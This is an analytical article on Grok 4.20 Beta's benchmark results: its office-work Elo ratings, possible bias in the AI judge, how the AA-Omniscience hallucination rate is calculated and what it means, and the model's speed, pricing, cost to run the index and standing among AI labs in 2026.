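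In GDPval-AA, Grok works alone on each of 220 office assignments, with no customer to question. The assignments are the public part of a collection of 1,320 from nine industries. Grok works inside Stirrup, an Artificial Analysis program that runs the model's commands on a computer and sends back the results. Grok decides when its work is good enough to hand in.

Once the judging model has compared Grok's files with those of other models, Artificial Analysis calculates the ratings that best fit all the verdicts, so a model doesn't have to be compared with every other model on every task. A model that usually beats strong models will have a high rating.

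Grok's launch rating of 1062 was 254 points below Gemini's 1316. In the standard Elo formula, Grok's expected share of wins is

1 / (1 + 10^(254/400)) = 1 / (1 + 4.3) ≈ 0.19

Grok should therefore win about 19% of its comparisons with Gemini. Both ratings have a margin of error of about 25 points, so the true figure could plausibly be from 16% to 22%. Against GPT-5.4, Grok should win only about 3% of the time.

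By late April, Grok 4.20 Beta's office-work rating had moved to 1045, practically even with Grok 4.1 Fast's 1042. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was more than a year old, had 1050 on the same leaderboard. Grok 4.20 Beta scored nine points higher than Grok 4.1 Fast on the whole index, but almost none of that gain came from office work.

The results differ partly because the support test checks only whether a model does the job, while the office test ranks its work against a competitor's. Grok could produce a spreadsheet that meets every requirement and still lose to one with clearer formulas and a useful summary.

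The support test had also become too easy to separate the best models. Grok succeeded on three more attempts than Gemini, out of 342. Ratings based on comparing reports can still separate them, because one excellent report can be better than another.

The two tests also require different abilities. A support case has a limited set of possible faults, and the customer's replies help the model find the right one. In office assignments, the model has to plan the work, decide what a client would want and notice its mistakes on its own. GPT-5.4's results are the reverse of Grok's, with the lowest support score of the three newest models and by far the highest rating for office work. A good result on τ²-Bench Telecom is therefore a poor guide to how well a model writes reports.

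Artificial Analysis also tested some chatbots in the form that subscribers use. Grok 4 had a rating of 882 in xAI's SuperGrok subscription and 982 in Stirrup. The Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini chatbots on the leaderboard also had lower ratings than the matching models in Stirrup. This is limited evidence, and nobody has published the same comparison for Grok 4.20 Beta. Stirrup may still suit some models better than others, and Grok 4.20 Beta might do better with xAI's own tools.

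Some listings leave out GDPval-AA, so they don't show the weakness in office work. Design for Online gives Grok 4 an "Agentic Index" of 56.4 and cites Artificial Analysis, but the number is the average of Terminal-Bench Hard and τ²-Bench Telecom. By that method, Grok 4.20 Beta would score 68.7 and GPT-5.4 would score 72.4, a gap of 3.7 points. In Artificial Analysis's own agents category, where GDPval-AA has two-thirds of the weight, they score about 51 and 68.

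### Can an AI model judge office work fairly?

A human manager might disagree with the AI judge about which of two reports is better. Length, confident wording or neat formatting can sway AI judges, and a model may favor work that resembles its own. In March the judge was a Google model, so a bias toward similar work could have directly affected Grok's gap to Gemini.

Judge bias could explain that entire gap only if it made Gemini win four out of five comparisons against an equally good model. A smaller bias that raised Gemini's rating by 50 Elo points would have added only 0.4 points to its lead on the index.

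A general preference for a certain style is harder to rule out, because it could help GPT-5.4, Claude and Gemini alike. Some of that preference would be legitimate, since clients also care whether a slide deck looks professional. But Terminal-Bench Hard, which also requires long independent work, uses automatic checks instead of an AI judge, and it ranks the four models in the same order as GDPval-AA: GPT-5.4, Gemini, Grok 4.20 Beta and Grok 4. Four models are too few to prove much, and command-line tasks differ from office work, but the matching order makes it unlikely that Grok's low rating is mostly due to style.

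xAI's next two releases did much better with the same test. The April revision of Grok 4.20 had a rating of 1179, and Grok 4.3 reached 1500 at the end of that month, as Artificial Analysis reported. xAI may have taught its models to do better office work, or to present their work in a way that the judge likes. The ratings alone can't distinguish between the two.

In June, starting with the second version of GDPval-AA, Artificial Analysis replaced the single judge with a rotating panel of leading models. A panel reduces the influence of any one model's preferences, including a preference for models from its own family, but it does less to correct preferences that all the judges share. If every judge gives long reports higher scores, for example, adding more judges with the same preference won't help.

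The panel's own effect is also hard to measure because Artificial Analysis changed other parts of the test at the same time. It raised the turn limit from 100 to 250 and set the 1000 mark on the rating scale to human performance instead of GPT-5.1 without reasoning. GPT-5.5's rating fell from 1777 in late April to 1531 under the new version. Most or all of that drop could come from the new scale, so we can't tell from it whether the old judge was too generous. A direct check would be to have the panel judge the files that Grok and its rivals produced in March.

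## What does the record-low hallucination rate mean?

When Grok 4.20 Beta didn't answer a factual question correctly, it gave a wrong answer 22% of the time, which is its hallucination rate. In most of the other cases, it said it didn't know. The rate excludes questions it answered correctly, so it doesn't mean that the model was wrong on 22% of all questions or right on 78%. Going by the accuracy estimated from its overall score, it was probably wrong on 14% to 17% of all questions and right on only 23% to 35%.

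### How AA-Omniscience works

The rate comes from AA-Omniscience, a test of what models can recall and whether they recognise the limits of that knowledge (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). Its questions cover six domains: business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. An AI agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources and removed those that were ambiguous, repetitive or too easy. Each has one short answer, such as a name, a date or a number. One asks which county contained the 79-acre farm in a 1963 case before the Arkansas Supreme Court. Most everyday questions are much easier than this, so a model's error rate on the test is a poor guide to its error rate in ordinary use.

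In the test, the model has no web search or other tools. Its instructions ask for only the answer and tell it that admitting ignorance is better than answering incorrectly. Few users begin a conversation that way. Grok 4.20 Beta is unusually good at following instructions, so its low hallucination rate may be partly due to this guidance about admitting ignorance, and it may guess more often without it.

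The official answer to a question about the heating value of coal coke is 24.8 million Btu per short ton. The grading model should mark 24.8 as correct, 25 as partly correct because it is too coarse, and 28.0 as incorrect. A reply such as "I'm not certain" counts as not attempted. So does a reply in which the model says it doesn't know and then offers two possible names, even if one of them is right. Frequent hedging therefore lowers both a model's hallucination rate and its accuracy.

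### The three measures

Jackson and colleagues calculate three results from the number of correct answers (*c*), partly correct answers (*p*), incorrect answers (*i*) and questions not attempted (*a*):

Accuracy = *c* / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

Hallucination rate = *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*)

Omniscience Index = 100 × (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

The Omniscience Index is separate from the Intelligence Index. A correct answer earns a point, an incorrect one loses a point, and any other response earns nothing, so scores can range from −100 to 100.

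Suppose a model gets 30 of 100 questions right and 15 wrong, and declines the other 55. Its accuracy is 30% and its Omniscience Index is 15. Its hallucination rate is 15/70, or about 21%, because the denominator excludes the 30 correct answers. Grok 4.20 Beta's real results were probably close to these.

Because the hallucination rate leaves out correct answers, a model can have a lower rate than one that gets more questions right and fewer wrong. Gemma 3 270M, a tiny Google model, answered fewer than 1% of the questions correctly and about 32% wrongly, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got 55% right and 22% wrong. Yet Gemma's hallucination rate is 32% and Gemini's is 50%, because Gemma's 32 wrong answers per hundred questions are divided by the 99 it did not answer correctly, and Gemini's 22 are divided by 45.

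A model that declined every question would have a perfect hallucination rate of zero. Its Omniscience Index would also be zero, which would have put it fourth among the 36 models in the paper. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, but every model they tested attempted at least 42% of the questions. In version 4.0 of the Intelligence Index, which counts accuracy and non-hallucination equally, a model that always declined would have earned 6.25 points from this test, compared with about 4.8 for Grok 4.

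### How solid was the record?

In its launch thread, which Kuzevska quotes, Artificial Analysis put Grok 4.20 Beta ahead of Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model with a hallucination rate of 25%. The exact rate was 24.7%, for the variant without reasoning, so Grok led by less than three percentage points.

Artificial Analysis asks each model its 6,000 questions only once. Grok probably missed between 3,900 and 4,600 of them, so chance could move its hallucination rate by only a little more than one point either way. Jackson and colleagues also repeated the test ten times on a sample of models and found that the Omniscience Index hardly changed. Grok's lead over Claude was small but probably real. Grok also answered more questions correctly than Claude, whose accuracy was just 14%.

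Just before Grok's release, Artificial Analysis' results page, *AA-Omniscience*, listed hallucination rates of 0% for two older Anthropic models, Claude 4.1 Opus and Claude 4 Opus. Those rates would have beaten Grok's, but they were almost certainly missing values shown as zeros. Neither model has an entry in the page's accuracy or hallucination-rate data, and the firm had put Claude 4.1 Opus at 48% in November.

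There is little sign that developers trained on the 600 of the test's questions that Artificial Analysis has published. In October 2026, the firm compared 86 models on the public and private questions of a revised version and found an average difference in net score of 0.2 points. This doesn't rule out that developers trained models to decline difficult questions in general, which would be a legitimate way to improve.

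xAI soon broke its own record. In late April, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page had Grok 4.20 v2, the April revision, at 17%, followed by the March version at 22% and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro at 25%. By September the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page was 1%, and it belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a model small enough to run on a phone. Nobody would choose that model for its knowledge of law or medicine.

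The current version of the test leaves out questions that had become too easy. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. Claude Fable 5.2 has the best net score, 67, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Its accuracy is 79%, so it must answer about 12% of the questions wrongly. That is more than half of the questions it doesn't get right, so it looks rather poor by hallucination rate alone.

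### Does Grok guess less or know less?

The next table divides each model's results per 100 questions into right answers, wrong answers and everything else. It shows the change in Grok's behaviour much more clearly than the hallucination rate does.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate | Omniscience Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 41 | 38 | 21 | 64% | +4 |
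| Grok 4.1 Fast (reasoning) | 25 | 54 | 21 | 72% | −29 |
| Grok 4.20 Beta (reasoning) | 23–35 (estimate) | 14–17 (estimate) | 51–60 (estimate) | 22% | +6 to +21 (estimate) |
| Grok 4.20 v2 (reasoning) | 27 | 12 | 61 | 17% | +15 |
| Grok 4.3 | 35 | 16 | 49 | 25% | +18 |
| Grok 4.5 | 52 | 26 | 22 | 54% | +26 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (non-reasoning) | 14 | 21 | 65 | 25% | −8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (max) | 46 | 33 | 21 | 61% | +14 |
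| GPT-5.4 (xhigh) | 51 (estimate) | 41 (estimate) | 8 (estimate) | 84% (estimate) | +10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 55 | 22 | 22 | 50% | +33 |

The accuracy and hallucination rates of the two older Groks, the Claude models and Gemini come from the results page as it stood just before Grok 4.20's release. *SpaceXAI’s Grok 4.5 scores 54 to place fourth* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) gives the rates for Grok 4.3 and 4.5. The figures for Grok 4.20 v2 are derived from the firm's article on Grok 4.3, which reports that Grok 4.3 scored eight points higher than v2 on accuracy and eight points lower on non-hallucination. GPT-5.4's index of +10 comes from *GPT-5.4 Is A Substantial Upgrade*. The share of questions answered wrongly is the hallucination rate times the share not answered correctly. For Grok 4.3, this gives an index of 19 rather than the published 18 because the inputs are rounded.

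Grok 4.20 Beta got fewer questions right than Grok 4, even at the top of its estimated range. But it also gave fewer than half as many wrong answers, so its Omniscience Index probably rose. The biggest change was in the share of questions it declined or answered only partly right, which rose from 21% for Grok 4 to more than half.

One reading of the low rate is that xAI taught the model to recognise when it doesn't know something, which is what a user needs when a false answer could do harm. A lawyer who gets no answer will look the case up, but might put an invented answer in a filing. Jackson and colleagues suggest that models with limited knowledge and a low hallucination rate suit systems with a search tool, because the model can decline to answer when it doesn't know.

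The other reading is that the record is partly due to the model knowing less. A less knowledgeable model misses many questions it knows nothing about, and those should be the easiest to decline. As a model learns more, it is left with questions it half remembers, where a wrong answer looks more plausible. Artificial Analysis writes in its article on Grok 4.5 that larger models commonly know more but are also more confident in what they know.

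Model size gives this second reading some support. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reported Musk's statement that Grok 4 had 3 trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). He later said that Grok 4.5 had 1.5 trillion, three times as many as its predecessor, which implies that the predecessor had 0.5 trillion. xAI hasn't disclosed the size of Grok 4.20, but if Grok 4.20 was about as large as that predecessor, which was the next release, it had far less capacity to store facts than Grok 4.

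Lack of knowledge can't be the whole explanation, though. Grok 4.1 Fast was 25% accurate, near the bottom of Grok 4.20 Beta's range, but had a hallucination rate of 72%. It answered more than half of all the questions wrong. Most of the weaker models on the results page also guessed freely. xAI must have changed how readily its model answers, and the improvement over Grok 4.1 Fast was very large.

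Some of the apparent loss of knowledge may also be caution, since a model's accuracy falls when it declines a question it would have got right. The best way to separate caution from lost knowledge would be to rerun the same questions with an instruction to always answer. If Grok 4.20 Beta then came close to Grok 4's 41%, caution would explain most of the drop.

### What happened as later versions answered more

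After Grok 4.20 v2, xAI's models went back to answering more questions. Between v2 and Grok 4.5, wrong answers rose from 12 to 26 per hundred questions and right answers from 27 to 52. The Omniscience Index rose from 15 to 26 because right answers increased by more than wrong ones. Grok 4.5 declined to answer about as many questions as Grok 4 had a year earlier, but it got more of the rest right.

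Whether users were better off depends on how much harm a wrong answer does them. The Omniscience Index gives equal weight to the harm of a wrong answer and the benefit of a right one. If the harm were weighted twice as heavily, v2, the more cautious model, would score about 2 and Grok 4.5 about 0. If it were weighted half as heavily, as Jackson and colleagues suggest for a possible future version, Grok 4.5 would score 39 and v2 would score 21.

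Despite Grok's much lower hallucination rate, a user has no more reason to trust an answer from Grok than one from Gemini. Of the answers that the grader marked either right or wrong, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got 71% right. The figure was 69% for Grok 4.20 v2 and probably between 58% and 71% for the March version.

Someone who asked Gemini all the questions and threw away half of its replies at random would be left with about 28 right answers and 11 wrong ones per hundred questions. Grok 4.20 v2 gave 27 right and 12 wrong. For this kind of question, Gemini was the better choice even for a user who worried a lot about errors, unless Grok's lower price or higher speed mattered more.

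Grok's caution did help it against the other two leaders. Counting only right and wrong answers, Claude Opus 4.6 was right about 59% of the time and GPT-5.4 an estimated 55%. Both answered far more questions correctly than Grok 4.20 v2 but had slightly lower Omniscience Indexes. The March version may also have been ahead of them, but its estimated range is too wide to be sure.

Artificial Analysis has since given accuracy more weight relative to non-hallucination. Accuracy now counts for 10% of the Intelligence Index and non-hallucination for 5%, according to its methodology page, so a model that loses ten points of accuracy must gain twenty points of non-hallucination to keep the same index score.

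### Other hallucination tests

A second benchmark ranks xAI's models differently. NC-Bench's *xAI*, a comparison of five models, has a hallucination column in which higher figures appear to be better. Grok 4.20 Beta scores 96.3% with reasoning and 78.3% without. Grok 4 scores 89.5%, and Grok 4.1 Fast has the best result at 99.0%, although it did worst of the Groks in the table above. NC-Bench doesn't define the column, so it's unclear whether the models could search the web or whether the questions tested factual recall. Still, the results suggest that Grok 4.20's reasoning variant makes things up less often than the non-reasoning one.

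Kuzevska's questions to the chatbots included four hallucination traps, and the models could use the web. The app version of Grok that she used correctly declined to state a private company's revenue, the market shares in a category that nobody tracks, and the winner of an award that doesn't exist under the name she gave. The remaining trap asked how many Chinese aircraft had flown near Taiwan on 7 March 2026. Grok said there had been two aircraft and cited news reports, but according to CNN, the two flew on 6 March and no activity was reported on 7 March.

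ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all gave the same wrong answer, so it's unlikely that four models each made it up separately. They may have found the same report and mistaken its publication date for the date of the flights. All four had placed the flights on 6 March when she asked about the period as a whole. Four questions are far too few to estimate a hallucination rate, but the example shows a kind of error that AA-Omniscience can't detect.

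AA-Omniscience measures guessing when a model has no tools and its mistakes come from memory. With web access, a model can look up many facts it doesn't remember, so it has less reason to decline to answer. It can also misread a page, attach the wrong date to an event or cite a source that doesn't support the claim. A model could rarely guess from memory and still make many mistakes with search results, or the reverse. Google Cloud promises "consistently truthful and precise responses" from Grok 4.20 in its product description, but the AA-Omniscience result is too narrow to support that.

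### The claimed fall from 12% to 4.2%

Some articles about Grok 4.20 give a far lower hallucination rate. Build Fast with AI writes that the multi-agent variant cuts the rate from about 12% to roughly 4.2%, a 65% reduction, because its four agents check one another's work before replying. awesome-ai-radar's *xAI Launches Grok 4.20 with Built-In Multi-Agent Debate System* gives the same numbers and attributes them to xAI.

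No primary source currently supports the claim. Neither account cites an xAI document for the figures or explains which questions the models answered, whether they could search the web, or what the percentages are out of. awesome-ai-radar is also unreliable about the multi-agent variant, which it describes as available only to consumers, although xAI announced it for the API in its release notes on 10 March.

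The figures may predate the multi-agent variant. They resemble ones that circulated when xAI released Grok 4.1 in November 2025. If they are the same figures, they compare two single models and don't measure the effect of agents checking each other.

The idea is reasonable, because an agent with a search tool could catch another's false claim, though agents that share the same model may also share its mistakes. Measuring the benefit would require giving the single-agent and multi-agent variants the same questions and tools. Even if the 4.2% is genuine, it can't be compared with the 22% from AA-Omniscience. If it is a share of all answers, for example, the closest equivalent would be the estimated 14% to 17% of Grok 4.20 Beta's answers that were wrong on AA-Omniscience, where the questions are deliberately hard and there is no web search.

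## How fast and how cheap was the model?

At launch, Grok 4.20 Beta generated text about three and a half times as fast as GPT-5.4, and running the whole index cost about a sixth as much. By June its speed had roughly halved. It was cheap mainly compared with other American models, because GLM-5, a Chinese model with a slightly higher score, cost only a little more to run.

### What Artificial Analysis measures

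Output speed is the number of tokens a model delivers per second. In March, Artificial Analysis measured this from when the first piece of a reply arrived, so the figure left out the wait before that. The firm sent single requests eight times a day and published figures based on the past 72 hours, according to its *LLM Performance Leaderboard*. From 2 March, the headline figure was for prompts of about 10,000 tokens, according to its *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology*.

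Two other measures track how long a user waits for a response. Time to first token runs from sending the request to receiving the first output, which for a reasoning model may be the start of its thinking. Time to first answer token runs from the request until the answer begins, so it includes all the thinking. Someone waiting at a screen will usually care more about time to first answer token.

Speed also depends on what the model is writing. Some providers use speculative decoding, in which a small model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks them all at once. The guesses are right more often on predictable text, so the model writes it faster. Artificial Analysis varies its prompts for this reason, but a developer with only one kind of task may see a rather different speed.

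### Speed at launch

Grok 4.20 Beta ran at 265 tokens per second on xAI's API, more than twice the speed of Grok 4.1 Fast, according to the launch thread that Kuzevska quotes. gu-log lists 267, probably measured at a slightly different time. *GPT-5.4 Is A Substantial Upgrade* reports that GPT-5.4 ran at 74 tokens per second when OpenAI released it. At those speeds, Grok would take about 38 seconds to write 10,000 tokens and GPT-5.4 would take 135.

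These speeds are in the same unit because, until November, Artificial Analysis counted every model's output with the same OpenAI tokenizer. Models split text into tokens in different ways, so using each model's own tokenizer could have made the comparison unfair.

*Which Large Language Model Leads in Intelligence, Speed, and Cost?* (AI Info Trend, 2026) gives a wider comparison, using figures copied from Artificial Analysis while Grok 4.20 was still labeled a beta. By then, Grok had already slowed to 216 tokens per second. The blended price in the table assumes three input tokens for every output token.

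| Model | Tokens per second | Seconds for 10,000 tokens | Blended price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Super | 455 | 22 | $0.40 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 279 | 36 | $0.30 |
| Grok 4.20 Beta | 216 | 46 | $3.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 125 | 80 | $4.50 |
| GPT-5.4 (xhigh) | 73 | 137 | $5.60 |
| GLM-5 | 67 | 149 | $1.60 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48 | 208 | $10.00 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 28 | 357 | $0.30 |

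Artificial Analysis called Grok's result "leading speed for its intelligence". gu-log placed the model on the Pareto frontier for speed and intelligence, meaning that no other model was both faster and higher-scoring. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b were faster but scored only 36 and 33 on the index. Google's small Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite matched Grok at 266 tokens per second, according to *Open-Source Speed Demon*.

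Being on the frontier is less impressive than it sounds, since gu-log also put gpt-oss-120b there, 15 index points below Grok, only because it was slightly faster. A model can also easily lose its place. Nemotron 3 Super beats gpt-oss-120b on both measures, and at the end of May Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the larger Nemotron 3 Ultra had scored 48 at over 300 tokens per second. That speed was measured on a pre-release endpoint, so customers may not have got it.

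### Did Grok 4.20 slow down?

Every later reading is well below the one at launch, but the readings cover two versions of the model and two definitions of speed.

| Date in 2026 | Version | Tokens per second | Definition of speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| March, at launch | Original (0309) | 265–267 | Old |
| Undated, beta period | Original (0309) | 216 | Old |
| June | Original (0309) | 139 | Old |
| 27 October | v2 | 118 | Old |
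| 22 November | v2 | 132 | New |
| 1 December | v2 | 144 | New |

The June figure is from LLMBase, and the October figure is from Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.20 0309 v2 (Reasoning)*. The last two figures are also from Artificial Analysis.

On 3 November, Artificial Analysis began to calculate speed by dividing a model's output by the full length of the request, including the wait for the first token. This change did not cause the lower readings of 139 and 118, which came before it. The speed then rose. It could rise despite the added time because the new definition also counts the thinking tokens that the model produces during the wait, even if the API never shows them.

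Suppose a model writes 2,000 tokens of hidden thinking and a 1,000-token answer, all at 150 tokens per second. The old method divided the 1,000 answer tokens by 6.7 seconds, and the new one divides all 3,000 tokens by 20 seconds, so both give 150 tokens per second. Only idle time lowers the new figure. For example, one second in transit would reduce it to 3,000 / 21, or 143.

Artificial Analysis made several other changes the same day. The headline speed is now an average across different kinds of work, including agent sessions and 100,000-token prompts, all under sustained load. A request that fails on the provider's side counts as zero. The firm also uses each provider's own token counts instead of the common tokenizer. So we can't tell from a reading of 144 in December whether the model was faster than in October or slower than in March.

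Speed fell by almost half between the launch and June readings, which are comparable because they used the same definition, prompt length and version label. However, the listing shows live speed alongside test scores from March, so if xAI had quietly connected the old API name to the revised model, the June reading of 139 would belong to the revision. A developer who kept sending the same requests would have noticed the slowdown either way.

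My best guess at a cause would be traffic, if this were a bet; no published measurement settles it.

Providers process many customers' requests together on the same chips, and larger batches make each reply slower. A model has few customers in its first days on sale. Artificial Analysis forbids providers from running its test requests in smaller batches than ordinary requests, so its speed readings should fall as traffic grows. The intermediate reading of 216 fits a gradual decline. xAI may also have moved chips to newer models.

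Even at 139 tokens per second, Grok took 72 seconds to generate 10,000 tokens, about half of GPT-5.4's time. AI Benchmark Model lists GPT-5.4 at 203 tokens per second, but that is far above the March figures of 73 and 74 and the November figures of 68 to 74, so it was either a brief peak or a mistake.

### The wait for an answer

In October, Grok 4.20 v2 generated text quickly but took 19.6 seconds to deliver its first token, against a median of 3.9 seconds for models in its price range. A 500-token answer would then have taken only about four more seconds. xAI's API probably didn't return the model's thinking, so the user saw nothing for most of that time.

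Under the new method, Artificial Analysis measured a wait of 9.2 seconds before v2 began its answer on 22 November and 7.4 seconds on 1 December. The non-reasoning variant took just over one second both times, so v2 spent nearly all of the wait reasoning.

GPT-5.4 at its highest effort setting took much longer than Grok to start answering. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.4の知能、性能、料金の分析*, a page in Japanese, gives a wait of 80 seconds on 22 November, and Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.4* gives 162 seconds two days later. Because the figure doubled in two days, a single reading is unreliable, but Grok's wait was far shorter than either. At low effort, GPT-5.4 started to answer after 3.3 seconds, sooner than Grok, but its index score of 57 was for the highest effort setting.

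### List prices

xAI charged $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens, down from $3 and $15 for Grok 4. GPT-5.4 cost $2.50 and $15. A request with 10,000 tokens in each direction therefore cost 8 cents with Grok 4.20 Beta, 18 cents with Grok 4 and 17.5 cents with GPT-5.4. Thinking counts as output, so customers pay for it whether or not they can read it.

Optimizely's *Grok 4.20 Multi-Agent Beta (0309)* lists the multi-agent variant at the same basic prices as the reasoning variant, but they double to $4 and $12 for requests above 200,000 tokens. Input that xAI's servers have recently processed and stored costs a tenth of the normal rate. The reasoning variant may well have had the same tiers.

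The price of Grok 4.20 v2 has since fallen to $1.25 and $2.50. Artificial Analysis now gives it a blended price of $0.64, down 79% from $3.00 in March, but much of that drop comes from a new formula. The formula, set out in Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking Methodology*, assumes that 70% of tokens are stored input at the discounted rate. Under the March formula, the blended price would be $1.56, a 48% cut.

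### What it cost to run the index

A model that generates twice as many tokens as another can cost much more to run, even at the same list price. Artificial Analysis therefore multiplies the tokens each model used across the ten tests by that model's prices. In version 4.0 of the index, it counted each test only once, even where it repeated the test for accuracy, so its actual spending was higher.

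The bill for Grok 4.20 Beta was $484. gu-log puts this at roughly 70% less than for Grok 4, whose bill must have been about $1,600. Lower prices can't explain the whole drop. With the same number of tokens, the saving would have been

1 − 2/3 = 33% if the whole bill were for input

1 − 6/15 = 60% if the whole bill were for output

Any real mix of input and output tokens falls between these two cases. Even in the all-output case, the price cut alone would have left the bill at 40% of its old level, and the actual bill was about 30%. Token use must therefore have fallen by at least 25%, or 23% if the 70% reduction in the bill was rounded up from 69%. If input and output had each made up half of Grok 4's bill, token use would have fallen by about 44%.

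Published comparisons also suggest that Grok 4.20 used relatively few output tokens. Grok 4.3 used about 44% more than Grok 4.20 v2, and Artificial Analysis still found Grok 4.3 less wordy than other leading models. The extra output is one reason Grok 4.3 cost only about 20% less to run than v2, although its output price was 58% lower.

In the office-work test, a model that stops early uses fewer tokens but may submit a worse report. Grok 4.3 wrote more and had a much better rating on that test. The extra writing may have helped, but xAI could also have improved the model in other ways.

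*GPT-5.4’s Higher Performance, Higher Price* gives the bills for five rivals:

| Model | Intelligence Index v4.0 | Cost to run the index | Compared with Grok 4.20 Beta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 Beta | 48 | $484 | 1.0 |
| GLM-5 | 50 | $547 | 1.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 57 | $892 | 1.8 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex (xhigh) | 54 | $1,650 | 3.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (max) | 53 | $2,486 | 5.1 |
| GPT-5.4 (xhigh) | 57 | $2,950 | 6.1 |

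GPT-5.4's list prices were at most 2.5 times Grok's, but it cost 6.1 times as much to run, so it must have used at least 2.4 times as many input or output tokens. GPT-5.4 also used about twice as many tokens as Gemini, which reached nearly the same score at less than a third of the cost.

These bills are probably higher than what developers who run agents would pay. An agent sends the growing record of its work back to the model at every step, and the bills for version 4.0 were calculated at the full input price each time, although much of that text qualifies for the discount on stored input. OpenAI's discount for GPT-5.4 is also 90%, so applying the discounts would lower both bills and is unlikely to change their order.

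### Cost at equal capability

GLM-5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, is a better price comparison for Grok than GPT-5.4, which was a much stronger model. GLM-5's blended price per token was about half of Grok's, but running the benchmarks on it cost 13% more, so it must have used roughly twice as many tokens. It also scored one or two points higher, and anyone can download and host it. Grok's main advantage over GLM-5 was speed, since it was at least three times as fast in March.

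DeepSeek V3.2, another Chinese open-weight model, scored 42, the same as Grok 4. Its blended price was a tenth of Grok 4.20 Beta's, but it was about eight times slower. The Decoder called Grok 4.20 competitively priced "among Western models", which excludes cheaper Chinese models such as DeepSeek V3.2.

Gemini scored nine points higher than Grok on the index, but each run cost $408 more. Whether the higher score is worth the money depends on what happens when the model fails. On Terminal-Bench Hard, Grok succeeded in 41% of attempts and Gemini in 54%. If the ratio of their costs was the same on that test as on the whole index, each success cost about 40% more with Gemini. A developer whose software can check the results automatically might reasonably choose Grok and retry after failures. Retrying doesn't help with tasks that Grok can never do, and if a person has to check every attempt, their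 wages will quickly exceed the saving.

### The two-million-token context window

Grok 4.20 Beta has the same two-million-token context window as Grok 4.1 Fast, which covers the input and the reply together. Artificial Analysis estimates that this is about 3,000 A4 pages, compared with 1,575 for GPT-5.4's one-million-token window. A developer can send a large program or a whole archive of contracts in one request, without first choosing the relevant parts.

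No test in the index comes close to filling Grok's two-million-token context window. The documents in AA-LCR fill only about 5% of it, and even at that length Grok scored 59%, well below GPT-5.4's 74%. Its score fell to 18% without reasoning, so the faster-answering variant is a poor choice for long inputs. Grok is unlikely to reason better over two million tokens than over 100,000.

Filling the context window is also expensive. Two million input tokens cost $4 at the basic rate, or $8 if the higher tier applies, and output tokens cost extra. A developer who searches the text first and sends only the most relevant 100,000 tokens pays 20 cents for input. The search may miss something important, so the large window is most useful when the answer depends on details scattered throughout the text.

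## Where did xAI stand among the AI labs in March 2026?

xAI ranked fifth by its best model's score on version 4.0 of the Intelligence Index, behind Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Google had released a model with the same score almost four months earlier. Epoch AI, which combines a different set of tests, also placed xAI behind Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, but the gap was much smaller. It placed xAI well ahead of Zhipu. xAI was level with the best labs in users' votes on chatbot answers and on an IQ test.

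### The ranking by lab

| Lab | Best model in mid-March 2026 | Released | Intelligence Index v4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 19 February 2026 | 57 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 (xhigh) | 5 March 2026 | 57 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 (max) | 5 February 2026 | 53 |
| Zhipu AI | GLM-5 | 11 February 2026 | 50 |
| xAI | Grok 4.20 Beta (reasoning) | 10 March 2026 | 48 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.5 | 27 January 2026 | 47 |
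| MiniMax | MiniMax-M2.5 | February 2026 | 42 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V3.2 | 1 December 2025 | 42 |

The last three scores come from Artificial Analysis' *MiniMax M2.5* (2026), and most of the release dates come from a list kept by the research organisation Epoch AI. Alibaba is missing from the table, but AI Info Trend placed Zhipu's GLM-5 first among Chinese models, so Alibaba can't have ranked above Zhipu.

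GLM-5, an open-weight model, outscored Grok. It was the first open-weight model to reach 50 on version 4.0, according to Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5* (2026). Each score has a margin of error of about one point, so GLM-5 was probably ahead, but a second run could have produced a tie. Kimi K2.5 trailed Grok by about as much as GLM-5 led it.

If we count models instead of labs, at least eight were ahead of Grok, because OpenAI and Anthropic had three each.

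xAI soon lost fifth place. By 25 March, MiniMax-M2.7 had scored 50 and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro 49, according to Artificial Analysis' *MiniMax M2.7* (2026), so xAI was down to seventh. Running the index on M2.7 cost $176, a little over a third of Grok's bill. M2.7 was not yet an open-weight model. Çelebi (2026), in *MiniMax M2.7 matches GPT-5.3-Codex in software engineering tasks*, dates the release of its weights to 12 April.

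Meta had no competitive model in March 2026. Its newest models in Epoch AI's list were the Llama 4 models from April 2025. Meta released Muse Spark on 8 April 2026, and Artificial Analysis gave it a score of 52.

### How many months behind?

A gap in index points is easier to understand if we know when each rival first had a model about as good as Grok 4.20 Beta. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* lists three older models' January scores on version 4.0 of the index.

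| Rival model | Intelligence Index v4.0, January 2026 | Released | Days before Grok's API release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview (Google) | 48 | 18 November 2025 | 112 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 49 | 24 November 2025 | 106 |
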